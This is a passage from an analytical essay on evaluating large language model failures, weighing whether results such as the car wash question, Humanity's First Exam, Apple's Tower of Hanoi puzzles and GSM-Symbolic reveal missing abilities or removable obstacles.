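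They built 100 pairs of this kind, each differing by a small edit, such as replacing a couch with a lamp in a question about how to move it. All ten models they tested chose the more demanding action in 12% to 39% of the trials where nothing required it. Claude Opus 4.6 chose that action almost every time it was necessary, but also in 18% of the trials where it wasn't. It would have scored nearly perfectly on a test with only questions that required the more demanding action.

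In a separate test, Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The car has to be at the car wash whatever the distance, but the six models that recommended walking at 100 metres switched to driving at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres, depending on the model. Someone who asked only about a car wash 5 kilometres away would have seen no failure.

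The seventh model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving in all six wordings of the question at 100 metres, although Wunderlich had found it right only once in ten runs. The two tests used different distances and methods. Li and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to the two answers, without letting it write anything first. They also found that it only weakly favoured walking to a coffee shop 10 metres away. It may therefore have got the car wash question right more because it generally leans towards driving than because it took account of where the car has to be.

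The failure also occurs in questions that don't involve car washes. Tang asked models whether to walk or drive when returning a rental car to an agency across the street, and whether to walk or sail to a dock to get a boat repaired. Models averaged 40% on questions of this type. On a broader set by Li and colleagues, 14 models averaged 61.5% when something had to be present at the destination, and between 82% and 93% for other kinds of hidden requirement.

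*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that rest on an impossible premise, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The requests also include numbers that invite a calculation. The best model avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. Wu and colleagues selected requests that had already made a model fail, so the result doesn't show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use.

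The number of rewordings needed depends on how much the results vary between them. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to estimate that number, because a score from a single wording may not be reliable. For the car wash question, new wordings may no longer be enough. Marina Danilevsky, another IBM researcher, says the viral version has "been learned", so a tester today would do better with a new situation that has the same structure.

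### Ask people too

A common reply to the car wash test was that people would fail it too. Opper asked Rapidata, a company that collects human feedback, to put the question to 10,000 people with the same choice between "drive" and "walk", and 71.5% chose to drive.

Seven of the 53 models did better than that over ten runs. (Wunderlich says that people beat 48 of the models, but according to the scores in the post, they beat 46.) Tang didn't formally test any people, but asserts that every human sees at once that a rental car has to go back to the agency. Rapidata's result makes that hard to believe, at least for people in a hurry.

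With 10,000 answers, the sampling error is only about one percentage point either way. The sample's weakness is how people answered. Wunderlich describes them as having "two buttons and no time to think", whereas the models had to give a reason. Some people may have pressed a button without reading the question, and about half of them would have been right by luck. For this to explain all the wrong answers, 57% of the sample would have had to do it. That seems like a lot, so some people probably did make the same mistake as the models. An easy control question with the same two buttons would have helped estimate how many.

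Wunderlich also says that GPT-5, with seven right answers in ten, was about as reliable as the average person. But seven in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 35% to 93%. More importantly, the two numbers measure different things. GPT-5 answered the same question ten times, and its answers varied. Each person answered only once, so 71.5% is the share of people who got it right, and we can't tell from it whether any of them would have answered differently the next day.

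Li and colleagues tested people under better conditions, using trained volunteers who could also answer "both", "depends" or "neither". The volunteers chose the action that the hidden requirement called for in 96.5% of ratings. But Li and colleagues kept only the scenarios on which most raters agreed, so this figure is probably too high for unscreened questions. Rapidata's figure is probably too low for people who are paying attention.

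### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026 Google DeepMind published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test of whether models get easy questions right every time. The paper tested 18 models on 544 prompts, some with images. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

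The prompts come in 136 families, each with a seed prompt and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. Kelly and colleagues began by collecting elementary mistakes that people had shared on social media, then wrote new seeds so that models could not have seen them before. Each seed had to test a single ability and be easy to explain and easy for people to solve. A failure on it also had to look absurd for such a capable model.

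Finally, at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had to get the seed wrong at least once in four attempts. This filter is loose, because a seed that each model got wrong only 5% of the time would still have a 64% chance of passing. But it does remove the questions that models always get right, so the scores don't describe easy questions in general.

Human raters also answered the seeds. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, at least three of four raters answered each seed correctly, and their average accuracy on a single attempt was 90.8%.

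The five best models beat that, scoring 96% to 98% on single attempts. They also score 100% on the exam's lenient measure, which gives credit for at least one success in repeated attempts. The strict measure requires 16 right answers per family, four for each of its four prompts. On this measure the five models average 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%, and the weakest model scores 18.6%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict measures ranges from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

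The strict score doesn't show that people are more reliable than the models. The human score of 90.8% is for one attempt at one prompt, and a fair comparison would need people to answer all four prompts in a family several times. If people who are right 90.8% of the time answered the four prompts four times each, and their mistakes were independent, they would get all 16 answers right in only about 21% of families.

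### Why the errors must cluster

The same calculation gives too low a figure for the models. If a model is right 96% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of getting all 16 answers right is 0.96^16, or about 52%. At 98% the chance is about 72%. The five best models average 85.8%, well above that range.

Two imaginary models, both right 98% of the time, show how this can happen. One makes its errors at random, so it gets a perfect score on 72% of families. The other always fails on the same 2% of prompts and never on the rest. Since a family has four prompts, at most 8% of families can contain one of those prompts, so the second model gets a perfect score on at least 92%. The more a model's errors cluster on particular prompts, the more families it gets entirely right.

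OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model on the exam, is close to the second case. Faisal gives its single-attempt score as 97.8%, or about 48 wrong answers in 16 attempts at each of the 136 families. If the errors were independent, they would fall in about 41 families. Astra's strict score of 92.4% means that they fall in only about 10, an average of nearly five per family. One prompt that failed every time would account for only four, so in some families more than one variant must have failed.

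Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in school-level maths problems whose details they could vary. The models failed systematically on some versions rather than at random.

Clustering makes a failure more worth rerunning. If Astra's errors were random, a prompt it had just got wrong would have about a 2% chance of failing again, the same as any other prompt. But Astra was wrong more than a quarter of the time in the families it spoiled, so a repeat is much more likely. It was still right most of the time in those families, so a defender who gets the right answer on one rerun hasn't shown that the original failure was a fluke.

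Clustered errors also complicate a common warning about AI agents. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, points out that a small error rate on each step can add up to failure on most long tasks. If errors are independent and each step is 97% accurate, a 23-step task would fail about half the time. If errors cluster on certain steps, more long tasks will succeed, but those that include a bad step may keep failing however often the agent retries.

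Kelly and colleagues class 73% of the wrong answers on the exam as failures of visual perception. Rojas adds that misjudged positions, directions or paths account for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects for 23%. Visual errors are common partly because 316 of the 544 prompts, or 58%, include an image. But if all the visual errors came from those prompts, they still produced about twice as many wrong answers per prompt as the prompts without images.

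Extra reasoning before the answer helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbolic tasks. Most of the wrong answers on this exam come from misreading a picture, so a critic who cites a low score as evidence that LLMs can't reason should check the text prompts separately.

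## Separate a missing ability from an obstacle to using it

A model that misreads a picture of coffee mugs may still be able to count. So when a failure repeats, the next step is to find out whether the model lacks the ability or has it but can't use it under the test conditions.

Cognitive scientists describe this with Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence, the underlying ability, and performance, which is what shows on a given occasion under given conditions. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines the two terms without assuming that a machine knows anything. Performance is how close a system's behaviour comes to some standard of success, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or know the material but perform badly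 because of panic.

Millière and Rathkopf think that people who study LLMs apply the distinction almost entirely in one direction. They ask whether a good score reflects an ability, but take a bad score at face value. Millière and Rathkopf call the mistake with bad scores auxiliary oversight, because it overlooks demands unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, Hu and Frank tested models' grammar by asking which of two sentences was better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". They also compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences, which often gave better results. A model can evidently follow a rule of grammar without being good at answering questions about it.

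### Fair comparisons with people

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) asks when a machine's strange mistakes reveal a deep difference from people and when they are only superficial. *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* summarizes Firestone's advice as three rules: limit machines like humans, limit humans like machines, and fit the task to the species performing it.

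A dispute about nested sentences shows why test conditions matter. In "the keys that the man holds are rusty", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", although "man" is closer. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models on much harder sentences of this kind. But Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than anyone had tested on people.

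We should also judge people's and models' mistakes by the same standard. In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) questions dismissing people's errors as slips while expecting near-perfect scores from a model. If we don't count lapses of attention against a person's grammar, we shouldn't automatically count similar interference against a model's. Otherwise, the people in the comparison have to take the same test as the model.

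### When a failure is evidence of a missing ability

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines the usual argument from failure. A model with some ability should do well on every task for which that ability is enough, so if it fails one of those tasks, we should be less confident that it has the ability. The paper compares the model to a student who does well on a tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests. The student may have memorised the tutor's questions.

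They accept that a failure can show that a model lacks an ability, but only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with the model having that ability.

The likelihood ratio is how often a model without the ability would fail, divided by how often a model with it would fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model without the ability would fail a task 95% of the time. If a model with the ability would fail only 5% of the time, the ratio is 19, and the failure is strong evidence that the ability is missing. But if an obstacle would make even a capable model fail 80% of the time, the ratio is about 1.2, and the failure is very weak evidence. Ruling out obstacles is therefore best treated as a matter of degree. A possible obstacle weakens the evidence only as much as it would raise a capable model's failure rate, which a tester can measure.

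### Common obstacles and how to check for them

**Input format.** Before an LLM receives text, software cuts it into tokens, which are often chunks of several letters. "Strawberry" may arrive as "str", "aw" and "berry", which is why LLMs had trouble counting its r's. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a problem with perception rather than thinking. A tester can check by putting spaces between the letters, so that each one gets its own token, and trying several words. If the model now counts correctly, the tokens were the obstacle. Otherwise, it probably has trouble with counting. Tokens are only a partial excuse for a model that can spell "strawberry" on request, because it could have spelled the word out before counting.

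**Output limits.** A correct answer may be too long for the model to write. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 15 disks, this takes at least 32,767 moves. At about ten tokens per move, the full list would take about 328,000 tokens, which a model limited to 64,000 can't write. A tester can check whether length is the obstacle by asking for a program that prints the moves, or for a few moves at a time.

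**Lack of working memory or tools.** A student who can't do a sum in their head may manage it easily with pen and paper. Millière and Rathkopf give a similar example from Huginn-0125, an experimental model that can repeat its internal computation before answering. The model had to fill in what was too big in a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks in jars and has to buy larger jars. After a few rounds of computation it favoured "jars", but after more rounds it favoured "glow sticks", which is right. Researchers can check for this obstacle by keeping the question the same and giving the model more time to reason, somewhere to keep notes, or a way to run code. GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 when its harness preserved its reasoning, which suggests that newer models can face this obstacle too.

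**A misread question.** Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people often answer "two", even though they know it was Noah. According to Grzankowski and colleagues, early or smaller LLMs often did the same. A tester can check whether a model has the knowledge by asking separately who took the animals on the Ark. If it answers "Noah", it knew the fact but overlooked the wrong name in the first question. Asking whether the first question contains a mistake is a worse check, because it hints that there is one, unless the tester also asks this about questions without mistakes.

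**A habit that overrides knowledge.** In Sotala's story, Claude made a toddler think like an older child, but when he gave it the finished story and told it to make the thoughts fit the character's age, it did so easily. Sotala suspects that starting a new story triggers a familiar way of writing children, and that rewriting one doesn't. One can test for such a habit with another task that needs the same knowledge but is less likely to trigger it.

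Nobody looked inside Claude to see whether this is what happened, but researchers have seen something similar in small networks. Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer on modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, where 10 plus 5 is 3. The network formed a general method for adding before it did well on new sums, because answers it had memorised earlier were still interfering with its results. Its scores improved once further training had removed the memorised answers.

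### Knowing the method but not using it

Claude 3.7's trouble with the sliding puzzle is harder to classify. The model failed when asked directly, but succeeded after Sotala first asked it how to solve such puzzles in general.

Two things changed between these attempts. Sotala asked about the method, and Claude ran a program, so we can't tell which change helped. A better test would try all four combinations of asking or not asking about the method and providing or not providing code, and would repeat each in many new chats. If access to code were enough, the obstacle would be a lack of tools. If Claude had code available but used it only after someone asked about the method, the problem would be in how it chose an approach.

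Sotala thinks the second problem is common. If he is right, is it an obstacle or is it the missing ability?

Claude's failure arguably reflects an obstacle, because Claude could solve the puzzle under better conditions, and the question that helped contained nothing about the answer. People also fail to use what they know. For example, they often judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, which is impossible. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that nobody concludes from this that people can't reason about such probabilities at all.

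Sotala's question about method doesn't undermine the claim that Claude 3.7 can solve sliding puzzles. But it matters for the claim that the model can handle new problems by itself, which is close to what Sotala means by AGI. Seeing that a problem calls for a search algorithm is a large part of handling it, and Sotala prompted the model to do that part. A model that needs someone to ask the right question first lacks an important part of the ability to handle new problems alone.

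How much the model is missing depends on how general the help can be. Suppose one standing instruction, such as "decide which method suits the problem before you start", worked well for puzzles, software bugs and problems with toddlers. A developer could then add it to every prompt, or train the model to do it without the prompt, and little would be left to fix. If each task instead needs its own hint from someone who already knows what went wrong, that person is supplying the missing ability.

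The car wash experiments give some support to the first possibility. Jo's four-part instruction for working through a problem didn't mention where the car was, but it corrected most of Sonnet 4.5's answers. But a similar instruction mostly stopped working for Sonnet 4.6 inside a longer prompt, and both experiments used the same question. To settle the matter, someone would need to write the instruction first and then try it on tasks they didn't have in mind.

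### Apple's puzzles and the replies

The best-known dispute about obstacles began in June 2025, when Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing their rules. Each model got 25 attempts at each puzzle size. The models had to write out their moves without running code, and a simulator checked every move.

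On the easiest puzzles, models without extended thinking did as well as or better than those with it. Thinking helped with medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, all the models failed almost every time. As they approached that size, they began to write less reasoning, even though they were well below their output limit. Claude was nearly perfect at the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but almost always failed with eight, which takes 255. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

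In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus went further and wrote that the chances of models like Claude or o3 reaching AGI "seem truly remote". He admitted that his argument is weakened by the fact that many people also fail with eight disks, but he answered that AGI should combine human adaptability with the reliability of a computer. That standard is higher than human-level ability, so the result is weaker evidence under definitions that compare AI with people.

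#### Was the answer too long?

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote, was the most widely shared reply. Lawsen later admitted that he had intended it as "obvious satire", as quoted in *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral* (Kellogg, 2025). Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, calls it an error-ridden joke. It contained errors, some of which Lawsen corrected, but it also made at least two good objections that people could check.

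The first was about length. At ten tokens per move, the 64,000-token limit is enough for 12 disks but not for 13, so failures on the largest puzzles showed nothing about reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks. But Marcus pointed out in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* that the models were already failing at eight. The 255 moves needed for eight disks take about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the limit.

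Lawsen replied that models may cut their answers short well before they have to. One wrote, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". This explanation doesn't fit the eight-disk results very well. A model that stopped early would normally leave a correct but unfinished list, but Shojaee and colleagues report that the first wrong move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether the length of the answer was the obstacle in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from where the last one had ended, and ran ten trials for each size from three to ten disks. The model still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They struggled from four disks on, mostly by making legal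 moves back and forth without progressing towards a solution.

This is good evidence against output length as the main cause, but the change that shortened the output may also have added a difficulty. A model that starts in the middle of the puzzle has to work out how far the solution has got, which it doesn't have to do when it writes the whole list from the beginning.

#### Did small errors add up?

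*A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) suggests that small errors added up, as they can in any long task. With 13 disks, a model that is 99.99% accurate on each move would get all 8,191 moves right only 44% of the time.

Apple's own results allow a rough test of this. Suppose "nearly perfect" with five disks means 95%. The accuracy per move is then 0.95^(1/31), or about 99.83%. If it stayed the same in larger puzzles, Claude's results should have looked like this:

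| Disks | Moves | Expected success | Claude 3.7 with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 95% (assumed) | Nearly perfect |
| 7 | 127 | 81% | Below 80% |
| 8 | 255 | 66% | Almost none |

Accumulating errors might account for the result with seven disks, but not for the collapse at eight. The error rate per move must have risen, perhaps because the model had to keep track of more disks or because it reasoned less. Shojaee and colleagues set DeepSeek R1's temperature to zero to remove random variation in its answers, and it still collapsed. That rules out bad luck in picking tokens as the main cause, but a model can make mistakes without randomness.

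They also gave the models the algorithm to follow, and this didn't help. Mirzadeh told Marcus that this result was a central part of their case. But if the models fail even when given the method, their problem is in carrying it out. Lawsen asked several of the same or similar models for a program that solves 15 disks, and they usually wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. So the models could work out or recall the solution, but they couldn't reliably execute hundreds of its steps by themselves.

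#### Was the puzzle impossible?

Lawsen's other objection was right. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but Apple had tested such puzzles and counted them as failures. The revised paper leaves them out, though it understates the reason when it says that "the puzzle dynamics shift considerably" from six pairs.

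Shojaee and colleagues answer that most models had already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves. This was the strongest part of their evidence, because neither a long answer nor an impossible puzzle can explain the failure. They suspected that the models had seen few examples of the puzzle in training.

It was soon no longer a general failure of reasoning models. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with two-person boats, the kind Apple had used for three pairs. It also reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves. It did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, a much shorter puzzle that leaves very little room for error. So the number of moves is a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is for a model.

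#### Should the models have had tools?

Khan and colleagues tested River Crossing with OpenAI's o4-mini. Without tools, it failed at five pairs with a boat for three, and it sometimes answered that solvable puzzles were "logically impossible". When it could run Python, it solved a puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat for four. Its first plan was wrong, but it found the mistake by simulating the plan and switched to a method that worked. With Python, GPT-4o, an older model without reasoning training, solved the small puzzles, but with 20 pairs it followed a bad plan to the end. These are case studies without success rates, but they show that access to Python wasn't enough to solve the large puzzle, because the model also had to detect that its plan had failed.

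Shojaee and colleagues, like Marcus, compare giving a model tools to giving a student software in a maths exam. The teacher who sets an integral already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the maths. Marcus adds that solving the puzzles with code is a victory for combining neural networks with symbolic programs, an approach he has long favoured.

The exam comparison is fair for a claim about what the network can do unaided, but less convincing for a claim about AGI. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic LLM as a model plus its harness, and describes systems that write and run code as part of their work. If Marcus counts a model that writes its own program as a success for symbolic AI, his objection applies only to LLMs without tools for running code, and hardly anyone now expects AGI to take that form.

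The models in this dispute are all from 2025 or earlier, and the limit at eight disks was never firm. In comments under Marcus's first post, one reader reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a correct solution for eight disks, along with code, and another said a model had solved nine. The systems that van Duijn and colleagues describe can avoid the problem by running a program. Apple's results are still good evidence that the models of early 2025 couldn't reliably carry out long procedures on their own, but weak evidence about what a system can do today.

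### Analogies in an unfamiliar alphabet

Millière and Rathkopf recount a second dispute, which concerned a single obstacle. In 2023, Webb and colleagues found that LLMs matched or beat the average person on several kinds of new analogy problem. One kind used strings of letters. If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become? The last letter moves forward two places, so the answer is MNQ.

Lewis and Mitchell then changed the order of the alphabet. Suppose the new order begins K, D, R, B, S, M. If KDR becomes KDS, then DRB becomes DRM, because the last letter moves forward two places in both. The rule is the same, but the models did worse, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

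Webb and colleagues replied in 2024 that the altered problems also required the model to count positions in an unfamiliar list, which LLMs did badly. When they let the model count with code, it could solve the problems. On this view, the model had understood the analogy but failed at the counting.

The reply is fairly convincing, at least for these problems, because counting seems to be separate from finding the rule. The model still had to work out that the last letter moves forward two places, which a program that counts letters doesn't do. People also have to keep track of how far to move along the new alphabet, but this is much easier for them because they can look back at it as they go.

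A simpler check would be to print a number beside each letter of the new alphabet, without giving the model any code. If its answers improved as much as they did with code, counting would be the likely obstacle. Another check would be to ask the model which letter comes two places after B, with no analogy involved. If it got this right but still failed the analogy, that would support Lewis and Mitchell's view.

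This dispute also concerns older systems. Millière and Rathkopf note that models struggled to count without code or careful step-by-step prompting, but reasoning models write out their steps by default and agents can run code. Difficulty with counting is therefore a weaker excuse for a current system. If a system that can do these things failed on a new alphabet, the failure would be better evidence of a problem with analogies than a similar failure was in 2024.

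### An excuse has to make a prediction

People can always think of an obstacle to explain a model's failure. They can say that a short prompt gave it too little context or that a long one distracted it. Accepting every such explanation is as bad a mistake as ignoring obstacles, because then no failure can show that a model lacks an ability.

An excuse for a failure is useful only if it predicts what would happen without the obstacle. For example, "the tokens hid the letters" implies that the model will count letters correctly when there are spaces between them, and that it will have trouble with other questions about spelling. "The prompt was bad" makes no such prediction until someone writes the better prompt. Output length was also a useful excuse, because it implied that Gemini would get past eight disks if it could answer in short pieces. Gemini still didn't, which made the excuse much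 less convincing.

Invented numbers can illustrate how informative such a test can be. Suppose a missing ability and an obstacle seem equally likely at first. If the obstacle caused the failure, removing it has an 80% chance of fixing the failure. If the ability is missing, the same change has a 10% chance of appearing to fix it, perhaps because it makes the task easier. If the failure goes away, the probability that the obstacle caused it rises from 50% to 89%, and if the failure persists, that probability falls to 18%.

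The second number, the 10%, is easy to forget. A hint that contains the answer would help any model, so success with that hint isn't evidence of what the model could do before. One way to estimate the number is to give the same help to a model that probably lacks the ability. If that model improves just as much, the help itself explains the improvement. Whoever offers the excuse should write down the change and the expected result before running the test, because after a failure it is easy to blame a different obstacle.

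## Judge how much weight the failure deserves

A failure can repeat reliably, have no obvious obstacle behind it, and still be weak evidence about AGI. Here the claim about limits is that LLMs need new breakthroughs to reach AGI, and its rival is that further development of the current approach will be enough. The failure's weight depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the failure is if the claim is true than if the rival is true. Seeing the failure multiplies the odds of the claim by this ratio.

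Here are two failures with invented probabilities:

| Failure | If breakthroughs are needed | If they aren't | Ratio | A 50% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model miscounts the letters in a word | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 54% |
| The model keeps failing across a generated family of simple problems | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 83% |

The persistent failure is less likely than the miscount whichever side is right. It is still much stronger evidence, because such a failure would be very surprising if the current approach were enough. People who cite failures often argue only for the first column of numbers. They explain why a system without real understanding would miscount letters, but they don't ask how often a system on course for AGI would do the same. It might do so quite often, since tokens hide the letters.

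### What raises the ratio

A failure is more informative if the model can't have practised the task. People who think LLMs handle only close copies of their training data and people who think LLMs learn general methods both expect them to succeed at familiar tasks, so the two views differ only on unfamiliar ones. But some new tasks are less useful because they closely resemble a famous task with a different answer. A model that gets one wrong may have the ability but follow a habit, as people do when they answer "two" to the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, even though they know it was Noah.

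A failure across a whole family of problems is better evidence than a failure on one, because any system will sometimes fail because of an unlucky wording. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) built families from questions like this: "Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have?" The answer is M + 1, because Alice is a sister too. They changed only the two numbers, which were never above 7, and asked GPT-4 each version 60 times. It was right nearly every time on one version and wrong nearly every time on another. A model that had found the rule would have done about equally well on both.

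They also checked simpler explanations. Models had no such trouble when the question was how many siblings Alice has, or how many girls there are in total, which is again M + 1. So the models could read the story and do the sum, but they could not reliably count sisters from the brother's side.

Further development of the current approach would mostly bring more reasoning, better tools and larger models. If the approach is on course to reach AGI, its failures should shrink as developers add these things, so a failure that doesn't shrink is hard to explain. The failure on the problem about Alice's family shrank only partly. Reasoning models such as o1-mini and DeepSeek R1 did clearly better than ordinary LLMs, but how well they did still depended on the numbers in the problem. Those models are now about two years old.

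A failure also counts for more if someone predicted it from a stated mechanism, since people can make almost any failure fit a theory afterwards. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) gives an example. In a well-known kind of story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that John would still think the cat was in the basket. Ullman reasoned that the model might have learned only that people in such stories look in the wrong place. If so, it would give the same answer for Mark, who had moved the cat himself.

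The prediction held. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability to Mark thinking the cat was in the basket. When the sentence was about where Mark would look, it gave the basket 54% and the box 43%. The mechanism and the result appear in the same paper, so a reader can't check which came first, but the prediction was specific and could easily have failed.

Finally, a failure deserves more weight if many other tasks depend on the missing ability. Counting letters is useful for little besides crosswords, whereas keeping track of what has changed is part of planning, programming and following a story, so a system on course for AGI should have learned to do it early. But if an ability is necessary for programming and the model programs well, the model probably has that ability in some form, and the failure has a narrower cause. A critic who calls the ability essential has to explain how the model programs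 well without it.

By these standards, Claude 3.7's failure on the sliding puzzle is modest evidence. The arrangement was probably new to the model, and keeping track of objects matters for many tasks. But Sotala tested one arrangement rather than a family of them, and he explained the result only after seeing it. Claude also no longer failed once he had asked about the method and it ran a program. The failure seems closer to the miscounted letters than to the persistent failure.

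### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

Apple researchers popularised testing models on a family of problems with *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school maths questions that many models had probably seen in training. They turned the names and numbers into variables and generated 50 new versions of each question. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions. Gemma2-9B, for example, fell from 87% to 79.1%. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

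Mirzadeh and colleagues then added irrelevant remarks to math questions. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The total is 190, but Llama3-8B and o1-mini both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Remarks like this lowered every model's score, and GPT-4o's fell from 94.9% to 63.1%. The researchers suggested that LLMs try to reproduce steps they have seen in training rather than reason logically.

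Changing the numbers in the questions did not lower the best models' scores much. GPT-4o scored 95% on the original questions and 94.9% on the new ones, o1-mini improved slightly, and o1-preview fell from 96% to 92.7%.

The drop was also less certain than it looked for the other models. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* points out that each model answered only 100 original questions, so its score on them is uncertain. Phi-3.5-mini got 88% of them right, which fits a true rate anywhere from about 80% to 93%. Its 82.1% on the new versions is within that range. By this test, chance could plausibly explain the difference for 21 of the 25 models. Of the other four, three did worse on the new questions and one did better.

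Even those four may be too many. Gemma-7b and its variant trained to follow instructions have identical published scores and error margins on the new versions, although their scores on the original questions differ by 17 points. The same is true of Llama3-8b and its variant, which differ by 13 points on the originals. This looks like a copying error, which would explain why Gemma-7b seemed to do so much worse on the new questions and why Llama3-8b was the only model that did significantly better.

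Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that the differences are significant for nearly all models if the score on the original questions is treated as a fixed number, but concede that the differences aren't significant otherwise. Treating the score as fixed makes sense for a conclusion about those 100 questions, but their conclusion was about reasoning in general, so the critics' assumption seems better.

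The critics' test also has a weakness, as it ignores that each new question is a version of an old one. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the models, took this into account, and found a significant change in eight. They also found that the new versions contain larger numbers than the originals, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had thought wasn't a problem. Allowing for the larger numbers removed the effect in four of the eight.

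Larger numbers matter because a model can set up a problem correctly and then make an arithmetic mistake. One original question involves 62 toys, while its new versions have between 100 and 500. The critique in ICLR Blogposts used Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy at simple addition to estimate that numbers this large would lower the model's accuracy on that question by 4.5 percentage points. Its accuracy across all questions fell by 5.9 points. The estimate covers only one question, but arithmetic could account for much of the fall.

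The causes also differed from model to model. Długosz and colleagues found that phi-2's problem disappeared when it wrote code to do the arithmetic, while gemma-2b did equally well on old and new questions if the worked examples in the prompt began by listing the given quantities. For gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, the only explanation they found was that the models were repeating patterns from training. These models are all small and none is recent, but the finding weakens the case that the lower scores are evidence of one general defect.

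The drops from irrelevant remarks are harder to dismiss, since the critics agree they were too large to be chance. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple hadn't released the questions, so Opus wrote 945 new remarks, of which GPT-5.5 judged only 117 truly irrelevant. Scores dropped much as they had in 2024 when all 945 were used, but with just the 117, no model's drop was distinguishable from zero. The paper's suggested explanation is that models reasonably assume a questioner mentions something because it matters.

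This explanation works for some remarks, such as one that gives a second price for the same item. It works less well for the kiwis, because small kiwis still count as kiwis. Asking one LLM which remarks might confuse another is also somewhat circular, since the check may have removed exactly those questions that LLMs tend to get wrong and people don't. A second judge, Opus, passed 36% of the remarks, compared with GPT-5.5's 12%. The drop was indistinguishable from zero with either selection, which eases this concern a little. Asking people to solve the rejected questions would help more.

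### Ordering up to 1,024 people

*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) builds on this work but uses problems of increasing size. In competence-based evaluation, a tester names an ability, writes a generator for problems that require it, and counts the ability as present only if the model answers correctly at every size and in every equivalent wording. A finite test can't establish this, but it can find failures.

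In their example, they give a model the names of the people in a queue and one comparison for each pair of neighbours, with the comparisons in random order. They then ask whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. The queue has between 4 and 1,024 people, but the rule for working out the answer stays the same. They write each problem in two ways. In the second, they change some sentences like "Amy is in front of Bob" to "Bob is behind Amy" and reshuffle everything.

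With 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 was right on 77.5% of the problems in their original wording, but right on both wordings only 56.8% of the time:

| GPT-4.1 | 4 people | 1,024 people |
|---|---|---|
| Both wordings right | 97.0% | 56.8% |
| Only one right | 2.5% | 32.7% |
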